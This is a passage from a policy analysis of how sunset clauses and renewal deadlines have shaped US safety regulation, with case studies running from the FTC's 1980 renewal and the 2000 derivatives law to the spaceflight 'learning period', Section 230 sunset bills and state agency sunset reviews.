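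A separate bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would set national safety standards for self-driving vehicles, override state laws on them and allow vehicles without manual controls. An industry group that represents Waymo and other companies pushed for it, and unions opposed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Ohio Republican Bob Latta, presented it as a way to settle open questions about public and passenger safety, according to *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (Briceno, 2026). In February the bill passed a subcommittee by a single vote. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had cosponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted no. It also reported concerns about overriding state laws and about whether the bill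 required enough data. Dingell still expected the two parties to agree on a bill eventually.

The full committee then left the dispute out of the transport package. It contributed the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which contained no major self-driving provisions, as Peters and colleagues note. The committee approved the bill 48 to 1, according to Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions*. Consumer Reports praised the bill for tightening safety rules. The bill would address electronic door latches that can trap people after a crash, extend automatic braking protections to cyclists and motorcyclists, and deal with misleading claims about automation.

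| Bill | Main provisions on vehicles | Most recent committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| BUILD America 250 Act | A federal standard and safety cases for driverless trucks; existing preemption applies to them | 62–2, full committee |
| Motor Vehicle Modernization Act | New safety requirements for vehicles; no major self-driving provisions | 48–1, full committee |
| SELF DRIVE Act | National standards for self-driving vehicles; preemption of state laws; vehicles without manual controls | 12–11, subcommittee |

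The votes suggest that a must-pass bill picks up provisions the committees already agree on and may lose those that could stop it from passing. If the self-driving car companies' provisions failed, the companies would still face the 2,500-vehicle cap and the state laws they disliked, but Congress could still fund roads and transit.

### An extension instead of a renewal

Congress did not finish the renewal on time, so in August and September it passed a stopgap that extended the transport programs to December 11. The vote was 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House. Without the stopgap, the programs would have shut down on October 1, according to *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026), an update from APTA, the public transit industry's trade association. The stopgap left out one source of guaranteed money in the old law. In *Division J Coalition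 Urges Congress to Restore Guaranteed Transportation Funding*, Wood (2026) estimates the gap at $36.8 billion a year. Most of the lobbying around the extension has therefore been about money, and little of it has involved self-driving vehicles.

The full House never voted on the BUILD America 250 Act, which will die when the current Congress ends in January. Democrats won the House in November, and Rick Larsen, who is expected to lead the transportation committee, wants to use the bill as the starting point for talks in 2027. Davis (2026) objects in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that as many as a third of the committee's seats may change hands and that the new members should write their own bill. Davis works for Transportation for America, which opposed the bill for reasons mostly unrelated to self-driving trucks. If Larsen prevails, the 2027 talks will start from a draft that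 already contains language the truck companies like.

The companies can also get some of what they want without Congress. According to Covington, the two federal agencies that regulate cars and trucks are working to prepare for large-scale deployment while pursuing a deregulatory agenda. Those efforts don't depend on a renewal date, but an agency can't raise a cap that Congress has written into law.

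Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the Senate committee in charge of highways, wants to extend the current programs through September 2027. The extension may need as much as $5 billion from general taxes, because the federal account that pays for transit is likely to run out by late that summer, according to Planetizen's *To extend surface transit funding, senate leader suggests government bailout* (2026). The transport programs would then expire in the same month as the FDA's drug and device fees.

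## What happened when regulators' own powers came up for renewal?

The aviation and rail renewal bills funded programs and also changed safety rules. Congress also passes bills that renew a regulator itself, and these can change which industries it may investigate and what rules it may write. Such bills in 1980, 1981 and 2000 took powers away from the agencies they renewed. Congress has also let two safety laws expire: a ban on certain guns and the security rules for chemical plants.

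### Children's television and the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US law against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 1978 it proposed to ban all television advertising to children too young to understand what an advertisement is. For older children, it proposed to ban advertising for the sugary foods most harmful to teeth and to make companies that advertised other sugary products pay for nutritional messages. In *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*, Westen recalls running this proceeding against the cereal, sugar, candy, toy and broadcasting industries. Cigarette companies joined the opposition because they expected to be next. The opponents raised $16 million, about a quarter of the FTC's annual budget.

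The FTC's authorization of appropriations had run out in 1977, and Riegel (1981), in *The FTC in the 1980's*, calls the agency's three-year authorization bill its "Achilles' heel". Businesses with quite different complaints about the FTC all turned to this bill. Michael Pertschuk, who chaired the agency, describes the fight in *Stoning the National Nanny* (1981). One friendly congressman told him that he couldn't support a rule on funeral prices because his campaign treasurer was a leading funeral director. Senator Wendell Ford, who led the Senate's negotiators, wanted to accept every industry's amendment from both chambers' bills so that the amendments' combined supporters could override a veto. Meanwhile, the appropriations committees threatened to withhold all the FTC's money until an authorization passed.

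President Carter promised to veto any bill that would cripple the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). On April 24, 1980, he met the negotiators and told them, issue by issue, what he would accept, and the senators backed down. The next day Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti advised that an agency without an appropriation had to stop work. Until then, agencies had kept working while Congress settled its disputes. The FTC's funding ran out five days later, and some House members refused to provide more until Carter signed limits on its powers. The FTC became the first agency to close under Civiletti's opinion, and almost all of its 1,600 employees had to stop work, according to Nextgov's *That time one agency shut down for one day and changed government* (2025). Carter approved emergency funding on May 1 and signed the renewal on May 28.

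The Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980 benefited several industries. Kintner, Smith and Goldston (1980) point out in *The Effect of the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980* that many of the limits the Act placed on the agency lasted only as long as the authorization.

| Businesses that benefited | Limit on the FTC | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasters and food companies | No rule on children's advertising on the ground that it is unfair | Permanent |
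| All advertisers | No new rulemaking on advertising on the ground that it is unfair | To September 1982 |
| Insurers | No studies of insurance unless a majority of the House or Senate commerce committee asks | Permanent |
| Groups that write product standards | No rules on their work under the FTC's main rulemaking power | Permanent |
| Funeral homes | A funeral rule could require price lists and ban certain abuses, such as misleading customers, but nothing more | To September 1982 |
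| Farm cooperatives | No investigation of conduct that their antitrust exemption protects | To September 1982 |
| Owners of trademarks such as Formica | No action to cancel a trademark because it has become an ordinary word | To September 1982 |
| Any business facing a new FTC rule | Both houses of Congress together could veto the rule within 90 days | To September 1982 |

The FTC had a fund to help outside groups take part in its rulemaking. The act also reserved a quarter of that fund for the businesses that a proposed rule would regulate, or their representatives.

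The one-day shutdown probably added little to these limits, since the negotiators had made most of the important concessions a week earlier. The longer threat to the agency's funding mattered more. Carter considered the congressional veto unconstitutional but signed the bill because "the very existence of this agency is at stake" (statement on signing H.R. 2313, 1980). As the bargaining example predicts, he approved terms he objected to because the fallback was terrible for his side.

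Beales (2004), who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau when he wrote *Advertising to Kids and the FTC*, disputes that lobbying was the main cause and argues that Congress was reacting to a proposal many people thought went much too far. Even the Washington Post, usually friendly to the agency, said the plan would turn the FTC into "a great national nanny". The FTC also relied mainly on the claim that the advertising was unfair, a standard with few legal precedents, as Mnookin and Foote (1980) complained in *The "kid vid" crusade*. Pertschuk admits to political carelessness and adds that by late 1979 any bill labeled regulatory reform would have passed the House by two to one.

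Overreach by the FTC is a good explanation for the limits Congress put on its power to regulate children's advertising, but it doesn't explain why Congress protected insurers from being studied or Formica from losing its trademark. Those companies benefited because a renewal bill was already moving through Congress and the agency had few supporters left. Public attention limited the damage, as *60 Minutes* criticized Congress's treatment of the FTC shortly before the Senate debate, and senators then withdrew or lost further amendments that other industries wanted.

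The FTC ended the children's advertising proceeding in 1981. Its staff had concluded that young children don't understand advertising but couldn't find a workable rule. According to Westen, only one program, *Captain Kangaroo*, had an audience in which about half the viewers were six or seven years old, so a ban that covered more programs would also have covered many with mostly older viewers. The rule might have failed even if Congress had not intervened. Congress's effect on the rest of the agency is clearer. Pertschuk reports that by late 1981 the FTC had not asked either committee for permission to resume its insurance studies and had brought no new monopoly case against a farm cooperative.

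The FTC regained some of what it had lost. The funeral rule, which organizations of older people strongly supported, took effect in 1984. Congress used its new veto in 1982 to block a rule on used cars, but lower courts found the veto unconstitutional, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1983.

The FTC's authorization expired again in 1982, and Congress didn't renew it for more than a decade. The agency stayed open because Congress kept funding it. An expired authorization was dangerous in 1980 because the legislators who controlled the money chose to enforce the authorization requirement.

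### Product safety in the 1981 budget

Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in 1972 to protect people from dangerous household products. Its authorization was due to expire in September 1981, eight months after Ronald Reagan became president. The new administration wanted to abolish the agency. Congress kept it but rewrote much of its statute in the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act, which contained many of Reagan's spending cuts.

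The most important change concerned voluntary standards, which committees of manufacturers and other experts write and companies choose to follow. The CPSC must rely on a voluntary standard instead of issuing a mandatory one if following it would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and most companies are likely to comply. When the agency starts work on a mandatory standard, it therefore has to invite industry to offer a voluntary one first. Congress also removed the agency's power to set requirements for a product's design, construction or contents, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. The agency could still set performance requirements, such as how fast a blade must stop, or require a warning label.

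Manufacturers also wanted more control over what the agency told the public. Television makers had gone to court in the 1970s to stop it from releasing accident reports. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had to take steps to ensure that such reports were accurate and fair before releasing them, even in response to a Freedom of Information Act request. The 1981 law also let manufacturers insist that information the CPSC publishes about their products include their comments, according to notes published by GovInfo. When a company reports a possible hazard, as the law requires, the agency generally can't release the report unless it has filed a complaint, reached a settlement or obtained the company's consent.

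This protection for hazard reports may lead companies to report problems sooner, because they don't expect immediate bad publicity. But parents may keep using a dangerous crib while the agency and the manufacturer negotiate. The preference for voluntary standards involves a similar trade-off. A committee that includes the manufacturers can often write a standard faster than an agency can, and companies are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. But companies can also use a voluntary standard that is just adequate to head off a stricter mandatory rule.

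These changes weakened the safety rules by the definition used here, since they narrowed the agency's powers. But they are poor evidence about the effect of renewal dates. A popular new president wanted a smaller government, his party had just won the Senate, and the budget law needed only a simple majority there. Congress could have put the same provisions in that law even if the CPSC's authorization had been permanent. The television makers' lawsuit shows what some manufacturers wanted, but not that they wrote the 1981 text or changed any votes.

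The changes to permanent law lasted more than thirty years, although the renewal that contained them authorized money for two. Congress didn't pass another full reauthorization until 1990. In 2008, after a series of recalls of toys with lead paint, it gave the CPSC more power and money but kept the general preference for voluntary standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008*. A decade later, the CPSC still had to defer to voluntary standards in most instances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act*.

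### Derivatives in 2000

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as corn or an interest rate. The 1974 law that created the agency required most derivatives to trade on exchanges that the CFTC supervised. In the 1980s, banks and securities firms began to sell swaps privately, or "over the counter". In a typical swap, a company with a floating-rate loan pays a dealer a fixed interest rate and receives a floating rate in return, so it loses nothing if rates rise.

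Swaps served the same purpose as exchange-traded futures, so dealers feared a court might rule that they were illegal futures, which could have voided trillions of dollars in contracts. The CFTC had exempted swaps on four conditions in 1993, but by 2000 the market met only one of them, according to Jickling's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (2003). Dealers wanted Congress to write the exemption into law so the agency couldn't revoke it. The futures exchanges, which competed with the dealers, wanted lighter rules for themselves.

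In May 1998, CFTC chair Brooksley Born asked whether this derivatives market needed more regulation. The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission said the same day that they had "grave concerns" about her inquiry, according to POGO's *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*. Earlier that year, Lawrence Summers of the Treasury had reportedly phoned Born to say that 13 bankers in his office expected a financial crisis if the CFTC went ahead, according to Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*. In September, the investment fund Long-Term Capital Management came close to defaulting on derivatives with a face value of $1.25 trillion, built on less than $5 billion of capital. A few weeks later, Congress nevertheless temporarily barred the CFTC from adding rules for the market.

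Born left in 1999, and that November the CFTC, under a new chairman, joined the other three regulators in recommending that Congress exclude most financial swaps from its authority. They reasoned that the traders were sophisticated enough to look after themselves and that nobody could easily manipulate interest rates or exchange rates through swaps. The agencies had quarreled over derivatives for years, so their agreement removed an important obstacle.

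The CFTC's authorization ran out on September 30, 2000, and Congress has usually used the agency's renewals to revise futures law. The House passed a bill in October, but the Senate's version never reached a vote. In December, negotiators put a new text into a large spending law, which took effect on December 21. Jickling's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)* (2003) sets out what it did:

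- Over-the-counter contracts on financial products, such as interest rates and currencies, fell outside the main derivatives law if both parties were financial institutions, other businesses or individuals with at least $10 million in assets, or certain other large traders.
- Similar contracts on energy and metals escaped most regulation, but some rules against fraud and manipulation still applied.
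- Contracts on farm products stayed on regulated exchanges.

The law also overrode state gambling laws that might have applied to these contracts. It renewed the CFTC for five years, and the agency welcomed the law in a press release as "a significant step forward" (CFTC 2000).

The face value of the over-the-counter market then grew more than sevenfold, to $672.6 trillion in June 2008. Face value greatly overstates the money at risk, but the risk was still large. The insurer AIG had sold $79 billion of protection against losses on mortgage securities without setting money aside, and the government committed more than $180 billion to its rescue. In *Foreword* (2011), Born cites the official inquiry into the financial crisis, which called the 2000 law "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". Born had lost the 1998 dispute and was a member of that inquiry, and four of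 its ten members dissented from the report. The CFTC had already exempted many of these contracts in 1993, so the market might have grown much the same without the new law, but the law removed the agency's power to reconsider those exemptions.

Born writes that financial firms and their regulators both urged Congress to pass it. By Carpenter and Moss's three-part standard for capture, the industry clearly wanted the change and worked for it. It is harder to show that the industry caused the change, because senior officials in a Democratic administration seem to have believed that the market worked well without much oversight. They may have learned this view from the industry or reached it on their own. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, now wishes regulators had done more, according to Stanford Magazine's *Prophet and Loss*. Robert Rubin, the Treasury secretary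 in 1998, said closer scrutiny had not seemed politically possible.

The renewal date gave the industry a regular opportunity but little extra bargaining power. The CFTC kept working when its authorization lapsed from October to December 2000 and again from 2005 to 2008. Congress also changed the rules outside the renewal cycle. It limited the CFTC's powers in 1998, two years before the deadline, and brought most swaps under regulation through the Dodd–Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis.

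### The assault weapons ban

The FTC, the CPSC and the CFTC all remained in place after their renewals, but with weaker powers. A safety duty that has its own expiry date can lapse entirely.

In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of certain semiautomatic rifles, pistols and shotguns, along with magazines that hold more than ten rounds. People could still keep and sell the ones that already existed. The House passed the ban that May by 216 votes to 214, and its sponsors accepted a ten-year limit to win enough votes. The expiry date may therefore have given the public ten years of a ban it would not otherwise have had.

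By 2004, the ban's supporters needed a new majority to extend it. President George W. Bush had said he would sign an extension, but he did little to get one passed, and Republican leaders in the House showed no interest in holding a vote. In the Senate, supporters tried to attach an extension to a bill that the gun industry badly wanted, which would protect manufacturers and dealers from many lawsuits. In March the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year one. The National Rifle Association then urged senators to reject the whole bill, and they did, 90 to 8.

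The federal assault weapons ban expired on September 13, 2004, and companies could again make and sell the banned guns and magazines to the public. A year later, Congress protected the gun industry from lawsuits without renewing the ban. The industry had to wait for that protection, but after the ban expired it no longer had to give up anything to get it.

In the earlier bargaining example, the industry side would accept a renewal because it wanted some rule. This lapse was so hard to prevent because a group that wants no rule at all gets what it wants from a lapse and has no reason to accept a renewal. The National Rifle Association has financial ties to gun companies, but much of its power comes from members who vote on gun rights and oppose such bans on principle. A renewal bill can't easily win them over with a longer deadline or a narrower definition.

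The evidence for the ban's benefits was also weak. A 2004 evaluation for the Justice Department found that renewing the ban would probably have small effects on gun violence at best, and perhaps effects too small to measure reliably. One reason was the large stock of pre-1994 magazines, which remained legal. Supporters of sunset clauses want legislators to consider findings like this, but the House never voted on whether to renew the ban.

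### One senator and the chemical plants

The security program for chemical plants had much broader support. A 2006 funding law created it with authority for three years, and Congress extended it repeatedly before giving it a fuller statute in 2014. By 2023, both the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, and the specialty chemical makers wanted it renewed.

Companies had practical reasons to support the program. It set security goals and let each plant choose how to meet them. Many plants had already paid for fences, cameras and controlled entrances, and Viscusi suggests that companies may defend a rule once they have paid to comply with it. The program also gave companies a way to have workers' names checked against the government's list of suspected terrorists, which only the government can do.

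After the House passed its extension almost unanimously, the Senate had only a few days before its summer recess. Supporters asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a full debate as long as nobody objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican and longtime critic of federal regulation, objected, arguing that the program needed closer scrutiny first. The bill probably had far more than the 60 votes needed under the ordinary procedure, but that procedure would have taken days, and Senate leaders didn't schedule it. Paul's objection stopped the bill, but the leaders' priorities also helped end the program.

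When the inspections and name checks stopped, plants could keep the security they had already installed, and many had good reasons to do so. The larger gap may be at new plants, and at old ones that bring in new chemicals, because their owners no longer have to tell the government what they hold. Officials can't advise a dangerous site they don't know about. The Toxic Substances Control Act, which covers the health and environmental risks of many of the same chemicals, has no expiry date and stayed in force.

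No chemical company had to ask for this result, so industry influence can't explain it. The expiry date gave power to a legislator who preferred no program and could delay a vote until after the deadline. Paul later helped delay the renewal of the cyber information-sharing law, which many large companies wanted. If the chemical-plant program had been permanent, a single supporter could have used a similar objection to slow its repeal.

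## What happens when the expiring provision is one industry wants?

In the earlier bargaining example, the safety side gained when the expiring provision was an exemption that companies wanted to keep. American examples only partly support this. Congress has extended a ban on safety rules for space passengers for more than a decade while asking for little in return, and it made a temporary ban on internet taxes permanent. A legal shield for companies that share cyber threat information lapsed in 2025, but a senator with an unrelated demand gained the leverage.

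### Safety rules for space passengers

In 2004 Congress gave the FAA authority over the safety of people on commercial spacecraft during launch and reentry, but barred it for eight years from writing most of the rules it would need. Congress wanted to let a new industry develop with fewer regulatory burdens, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026). Supporters call the ban a learning period.

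The FAA can still restrict a design or practice that has killed or seriously injured someone, or that contributed to an event with a high risk of doing so. It can also set requirements for the crew, whose performance affects public safety. Companies must warn passengers of the risks in writing, but the agency generally can't require a safety feature for passengers until an accident or near miss has shown the need for it.

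The table lists the main extensions.

| When Congress acted | Bill | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| February 2012 | FAA renewal | October 2015 |
| November 2015 | Commercial space law | October 2023 |
| September 2023 | Stopgap funding bill | January 1, 2024 |
| December 2023 | Short FAA extension | March 8, 2024 |
| March 2024 | Short FAA extension | May 11, 2024 |
| May 2024 | FAA renewal | January 1, 2025 |
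| December 2024 | Annual defense authorization | January 1, 2028 |

Only the 2015 extension came in a law about spaceflight. Congress put the others in bills it needed to pass for other reasons, such as the stopgap that kept the government open in the fall of 2023, as SpaceRef's *FAA Extends Safety Regulations “Learning Period” for Commercial Human Spaceflight* reported.

In 2012 and 2015 American companies had not yet flown a paying passenger, so supporters could fairly argue that nobody had learned much. The 2015 law also directed the FAA and its industry advisers to help companies develop voluntary safety standards, which could inform later rules, and to report on progress. Passenger flights had begun by 2023, but *Industry Calls for Extension of the FAA 'Learning Period' for Human Spaceflight* (Patton, 2023) reports that SpaceX, Blue Origin and Virgin Galactic asked a Senate subcommittee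 for more time. Axios' *Private human spaceflight regulation is up in the air* (2023) reports that Karina Drees, who led an industry federation, told Congress that early rules could "inadvertently freeze development before industry has had time to mature" and make spaceflight less safe in the long run. The Alliance for Space Development's *Learning Period and Informed Consent* compares the ban to the early years of aviation, when builders improved their aircraft over many flights before the government regulated them.

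Outside reviewers were more willing to let the ban end. The RAND Corporation, a research organization that the FAA hired for an independent assessment, concluded in 2023 that Congress should let the ban expire, even though much work on voluntary standards remained. That September, the FAA told Congress that it and the industry were ready to move to a new safety framework. GAO found that the agency was preparing for the work but having trouble hiring people to do it.

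An FAA advisory committee disagreed in April 2025, seeing no urgent need for a new framework because the industry "remains in an early development phase". The committee's members included SpaceX, Blue Origin, Virgin Galactic and Boeing, according to Flying's *FAA Readies to Regulate Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*.

The FAA has published indicators of readiness, but it admits that they have no specific metrics, so they can't settle the disagreement. The flight record gives the companies some support. GAO counted only 38 commercial space operations with people on board from 2018 to 2023, and rules based on so few flights could easily be wrong. No tourist or government astronaut has died on a commercial flight, although a pilot died in a 2014 test. But the original eight years ended before any paying passenger had flown, which shows that calendar years are a poor measure of learning. An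 end date based on the number of passenger flights would have made more sense. Critics also argue that companies would put more effort into voluntary standards if they expected the ban to end.

If the ban ends on January 1, 2028, companies will have no new passenger rules to obey that day. The FAA can't propose any until then, and it must take public comments and weigh costs against benefits before it finishes them. In 2024 it estimated that final rules would take effect around April 2028 if Congress didn't extend the ban again. At that pace, a 2028 expiry would produce rules in 2031 at the earliest, and companies could ask Congress to restore the ban in the meantime.

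### The internet tax ban

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states and cities for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access or discriminatory taxes on online commerce. Thirteen states that already taxed internet access could keep doing so. Congress extended the ban eight times before making it permanent in 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*.

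The states did gain something from an early renewal. The ban expired in November 2003, and Congress renewed it in December 2004, according to the Multistate Tax Commission's *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2023). The renewal extended the ban to DSL, high-speed connections that some states had been taxing as a telephone service. But it also let states tax internet phone calls and ordered a GAO study of what the ban was costing them. This resembles the trade that the bargaining example predicts, although the states also gave up something valuable.

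Later renewals were worse for the states. In 2007 Congress barred states that had voluntarily dropped their internet access taxes from reinstating them. It then extended the ban five times in spending bills between September 2014 and December 2015, once for only 11 days, without changing its terms. Congress made the ban permanent in February 2016 as part of a trade enforcement bill, as The Tax Adviser's *Congress Enacts Permanent Ban on State and Local Internet Taxes* (2016) reported. Seven states were still collecting $563 million a year in internet access taxes and had until June 2020 to stop.

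The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should End, Not Extend, the Ban on State and Local Taxation* had urged Congress to let each state decide whether to tax internet access. By one estimate, states and cities could raise up to $6.5 billion a year if they all applied their sales taxes to it. But a lapse brought in little of this money on its own, because a state would usually have had to choose to tax its residents' internet bills, knowing that Congress might soon restore the ban.

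Some people who want Congress to block state AI laws cite these bans as models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cited both the tax ban and the 2004 space law in 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee. He had proposed a moratorium on state AI laws the year before, according to the R Street Institute's *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*. Digital Liberty's *Senator Cruz Leads on AI* also compares an AI moratorium to the tax ban.

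The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove such a moratorium from a budget bill. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, Alvarez (2025) attributes the defeat to drafting and procedural problems and warns that many senators may still like the idea. Alvarez considers the tax ban a poor model because it covered one well-defined activity, while the AI moratorium would have affected state laws on employment, health care, housing and elections.

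Congress made the tax ban permanent and has already extended the spaceflight ban 15 years past its original end date. Legislators who would accept a proposed three-year preemption of state AI laws because it is temporary therefore shouldn't count on it ending on time. The states might have more leverage over AI, however. As Alvarez points out, a moratorium only pauses state laws. When it expired, the laws already passed would apply again immediately, and AI companies would feel the effect much sooner than spaceflight companies would.

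### The cyber information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share signs of a cyberattack with the government or with each other. It limits their liability, including under antitrust law, and exempts what they share from public records requests. New sharing loses these protections as soon as the law lapses, so its expiry should be a stronger threat than the end of the spaceflight ban.

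The law first lapsed on September 30, 2025. Congress restored it on November 12 in the bill that reopened the government, but only until January 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. It lapsed again for a few days before a funding law extended it through September and made the extension retroactive to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. The deadline is now December 11.

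The dispute behind these short extensions is about government pressure on speech, not what companies should do for the public in return. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, has blocked a long renewal. He wants an amendment that would stop the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The companies that need the liability protections can't offer him this, because it concerns how federal officials behave.

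Business groups have instead lobbied other members of Congress. On November 1, 35 of them asked the negotiators on the annual defense bill to include a ten-year extension (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Only the House version of the bill includes one. Trump administration officials also want a simple extension. In this case, expiry gave leverage to the person best placed to block the bill, who used it for a cause of his own.

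The lapses seem to have done limited damage. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organizations from starting to share. Daniel wants Congress to renew the current law for a medium term and use that time to update it for AI. The update could, for example, cover distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model's abilities by training another model on its outputs.

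Retroactive renewal protects companies that keep sharing warnings about attacks while the law has lapsed, so companies that expect it have less to fear from the next deadline. Congress has a good reason to offer this protection, because the public is also at risk if companies stop warning each other. But it reduces the leverage that the deadline gives to anyone who wants concessions from the companies.

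### Bills to sunset Section 230

Section 230, part of a 1996 law, shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post and over the platforms' decisions to remove posts. It has no expiry date. Some members of Congress want to add one so that technology companies have to negotiate over its terms.

In May 2024 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee released a draft bill that would have ended Section 230 on December 31, 2025, which left 18 months to agree on a replacement (Axios, *EC leaders propose deadline to sunset Section 230*, 2024). In December 2025 five Republican and five Democratic senators introduced a bill to repeal the section two years after enactment. One of them, Richard Blumenthal, said companies must "either negotiate sensible reforms now or lose your absolute immunity forever" (Office of Senator Lindsey Graham, *Graham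 Leads Bill to Sunset Section 230 Immunity, Protect Americans Online*, 2025).

Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a House bill the same week. She argued that outside interests would block serious reform unless Congress had to reauthorize Section 230 (Office of Congresswoman Harriet Hageman, *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces the Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act*, 2025). Hageman expects industry to have more influence without a deadline, which is the reverse of the usual worry about renewals.

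These bills have made little progress. Hageman's would end Section 230 after December 31, 2026, but it had no cosponsors by April, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 6746* (2026). The Senate bill had not advanced past its referral to committee by June, according to Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3546*. Tech Policy Press' *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* reported that members of both parties seemed hesitant to end the section completely at a Senate hearing in March. That month Senator Marsha Blackburn also included a Section 230 sunset in a draft federal AI bill, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026).

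The companies' main advantage is that Section 230 is permanent. Before Congress can threaten them with a deadline, it has to pass a law they oppose, and they can fight that law as hard as they would fight a direct reform. Congress could have included an expiry date much more easily in 1996, when the companies were small and still needed it to grant them immunity.

A lapse would also cause problems for the legislators threatening it. Without Section 230, platforms might remove more posts to avoid lawsuits, which is the opposite of what Hageman wants. In *New Bill Would Sunset Section 230* (2024), the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, accused the sponsors of the 2024 draft of "holding Section 230 hostage" and compared their deadline to the one for raising the federal debt limit. The group has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the comparison is reasonable. Companies may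 refuse to make concessions if they think legislators fear the lapse as much as they do.

### When companies have a reason to bargain

A slow or uncertain fallback greatly reduces what the safety side can get for renewing an exemption. In the earlier example, the exemption held strictness at 2, the industry side's ideal, and the fallback was a rule at 8. Suppose an agency would need four years to write that rule and had an even chance of finishing it. If each year counts for 90 percent as much as the year before, the period after the fourth year carries about 66 percent of the total weight. The industry side then loses the equivalent of about 2 points from a lapse (6 × 0.66 × 0.5) instead of 6. It will accept nothing stricter than about 4, so a safety side that writes the bill gets about 4 instead of 7.

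The public got even less from most of the spaceflight extensions, which changed only the date. One likely reason is that hardly anyone was asking for more. Space passengers are few, have accepted the risks in writing, and have no organized group like the families of the Colgan Air victims. An extension also spares the FAA the difficult job of regulating passenger safety. Its industry advisers warned in 2023 that it might lack the money and staff to do that along with its other work on space.

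Congress could give companies more reason to bargain by letting the FAA write the rules during the ban, to take effect the day it ends. It could also put a few basic requirements in the statute as the default, like the "hammer" Adler and Walker describe. Companies would then know what they faced without a deal, and might agree to a reasonable standard to avoid it. The public side must also be willing to accept the default. For Section 230, Congress could threaten to end immunity only for certain serious harms, which the law's critics might find easier to accept than full repeal.

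None of this would stop a later Congress from putting another extension in a stopgap bill. A fatal accident might, and the FAA already has the power to write rules in response to one. George Nield, who used to run the agency's commercial space office, told Axios that "rushed regulations are bad regulations", which is a good reason to prepare the rules before an accident.

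## Are permanent laws better protected from industry pressure?

The permanent 1,500-hour rule for pilots survived years of lobbying, while the chemical-plant rules expired because one senator objected to renewing them days before a recess. Such cases are a poor sample for judging whether permanent laws are safer than expiring ones, because people remember the renewals that went badly and few reporters cover a committee that extends a program unchanged for five years. It is also impossible to observe what would have happened to an expiring law without its expiry date. If the 1994 gun ban had been permanent, the Congress that protected the gun industry from lawsuits in 2005 might still have repealed it.

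Comparing how often expiring and permanent laws are weakened is useful only if the two groups were alike to begin with. If researchers found that legislatures had weakened 30 of 100 expiring safety rules over ten years and 20 of 100 permanent ones, the expiry dates might explain the difference, but so might stronger opposition. Sponsors often accept an expiry date because they are short of votes, as the gun ban's sponsors were, so the expiring rules probably had stronger opponents from the start. Even a crude count of this kind doesn't seem to exist for safety rules. The existing evidence covers state agencies, tax breaks, one chemicals law and a few recent AI laws.

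### State agencies under review

Colorado adopted the first American sunset law in 1976. By 2014 only three states had never had one, and five others had repealed theirs. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose 2015), a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, collects the results of recent sunset reviews in eleven states. In a typical review, auditors or legislative staff interview members of a board and of the profession it regulates, read the board's complaint records and recommend what to do. The legislature then renews the board, changes it, merges it with another or lets it expire.

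Legislatures ended 104 of the 505 boards and laws under review, or 21 percent. More than half of the reviews took place in Ohio, which puts many small committees through the process and ended 79 of 274. The other ten states ended 25 of 231, about 11 percent. Four states ended none, and Texas, whose program is among the best known, ended 14 of 79 between 2006 and 2013.

These numbers are poor evidence of whether protection got weaker. Maryland abolished its State Board of Electrologists, which regulated permanent hair removal, because it had too few license holders to support a separate board. A committee under the state's nursing board took over the work. A board can also survive with very different powers. In a small, unscientific sample of 15 reviews, Baugus and Bose found seven renewals with significant changes and five without, but they didn't classify the changes as stricter or looser.

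Many of these boards license occupations, such as accounting and physical therapy. If Stigler was right about licensing, license holders usually want their board to continue because it keeps competitors out. A board could then be renewed because its profession lobbied successfully or because it protected the public well, and the high survival rate doesn't show how often each happened.

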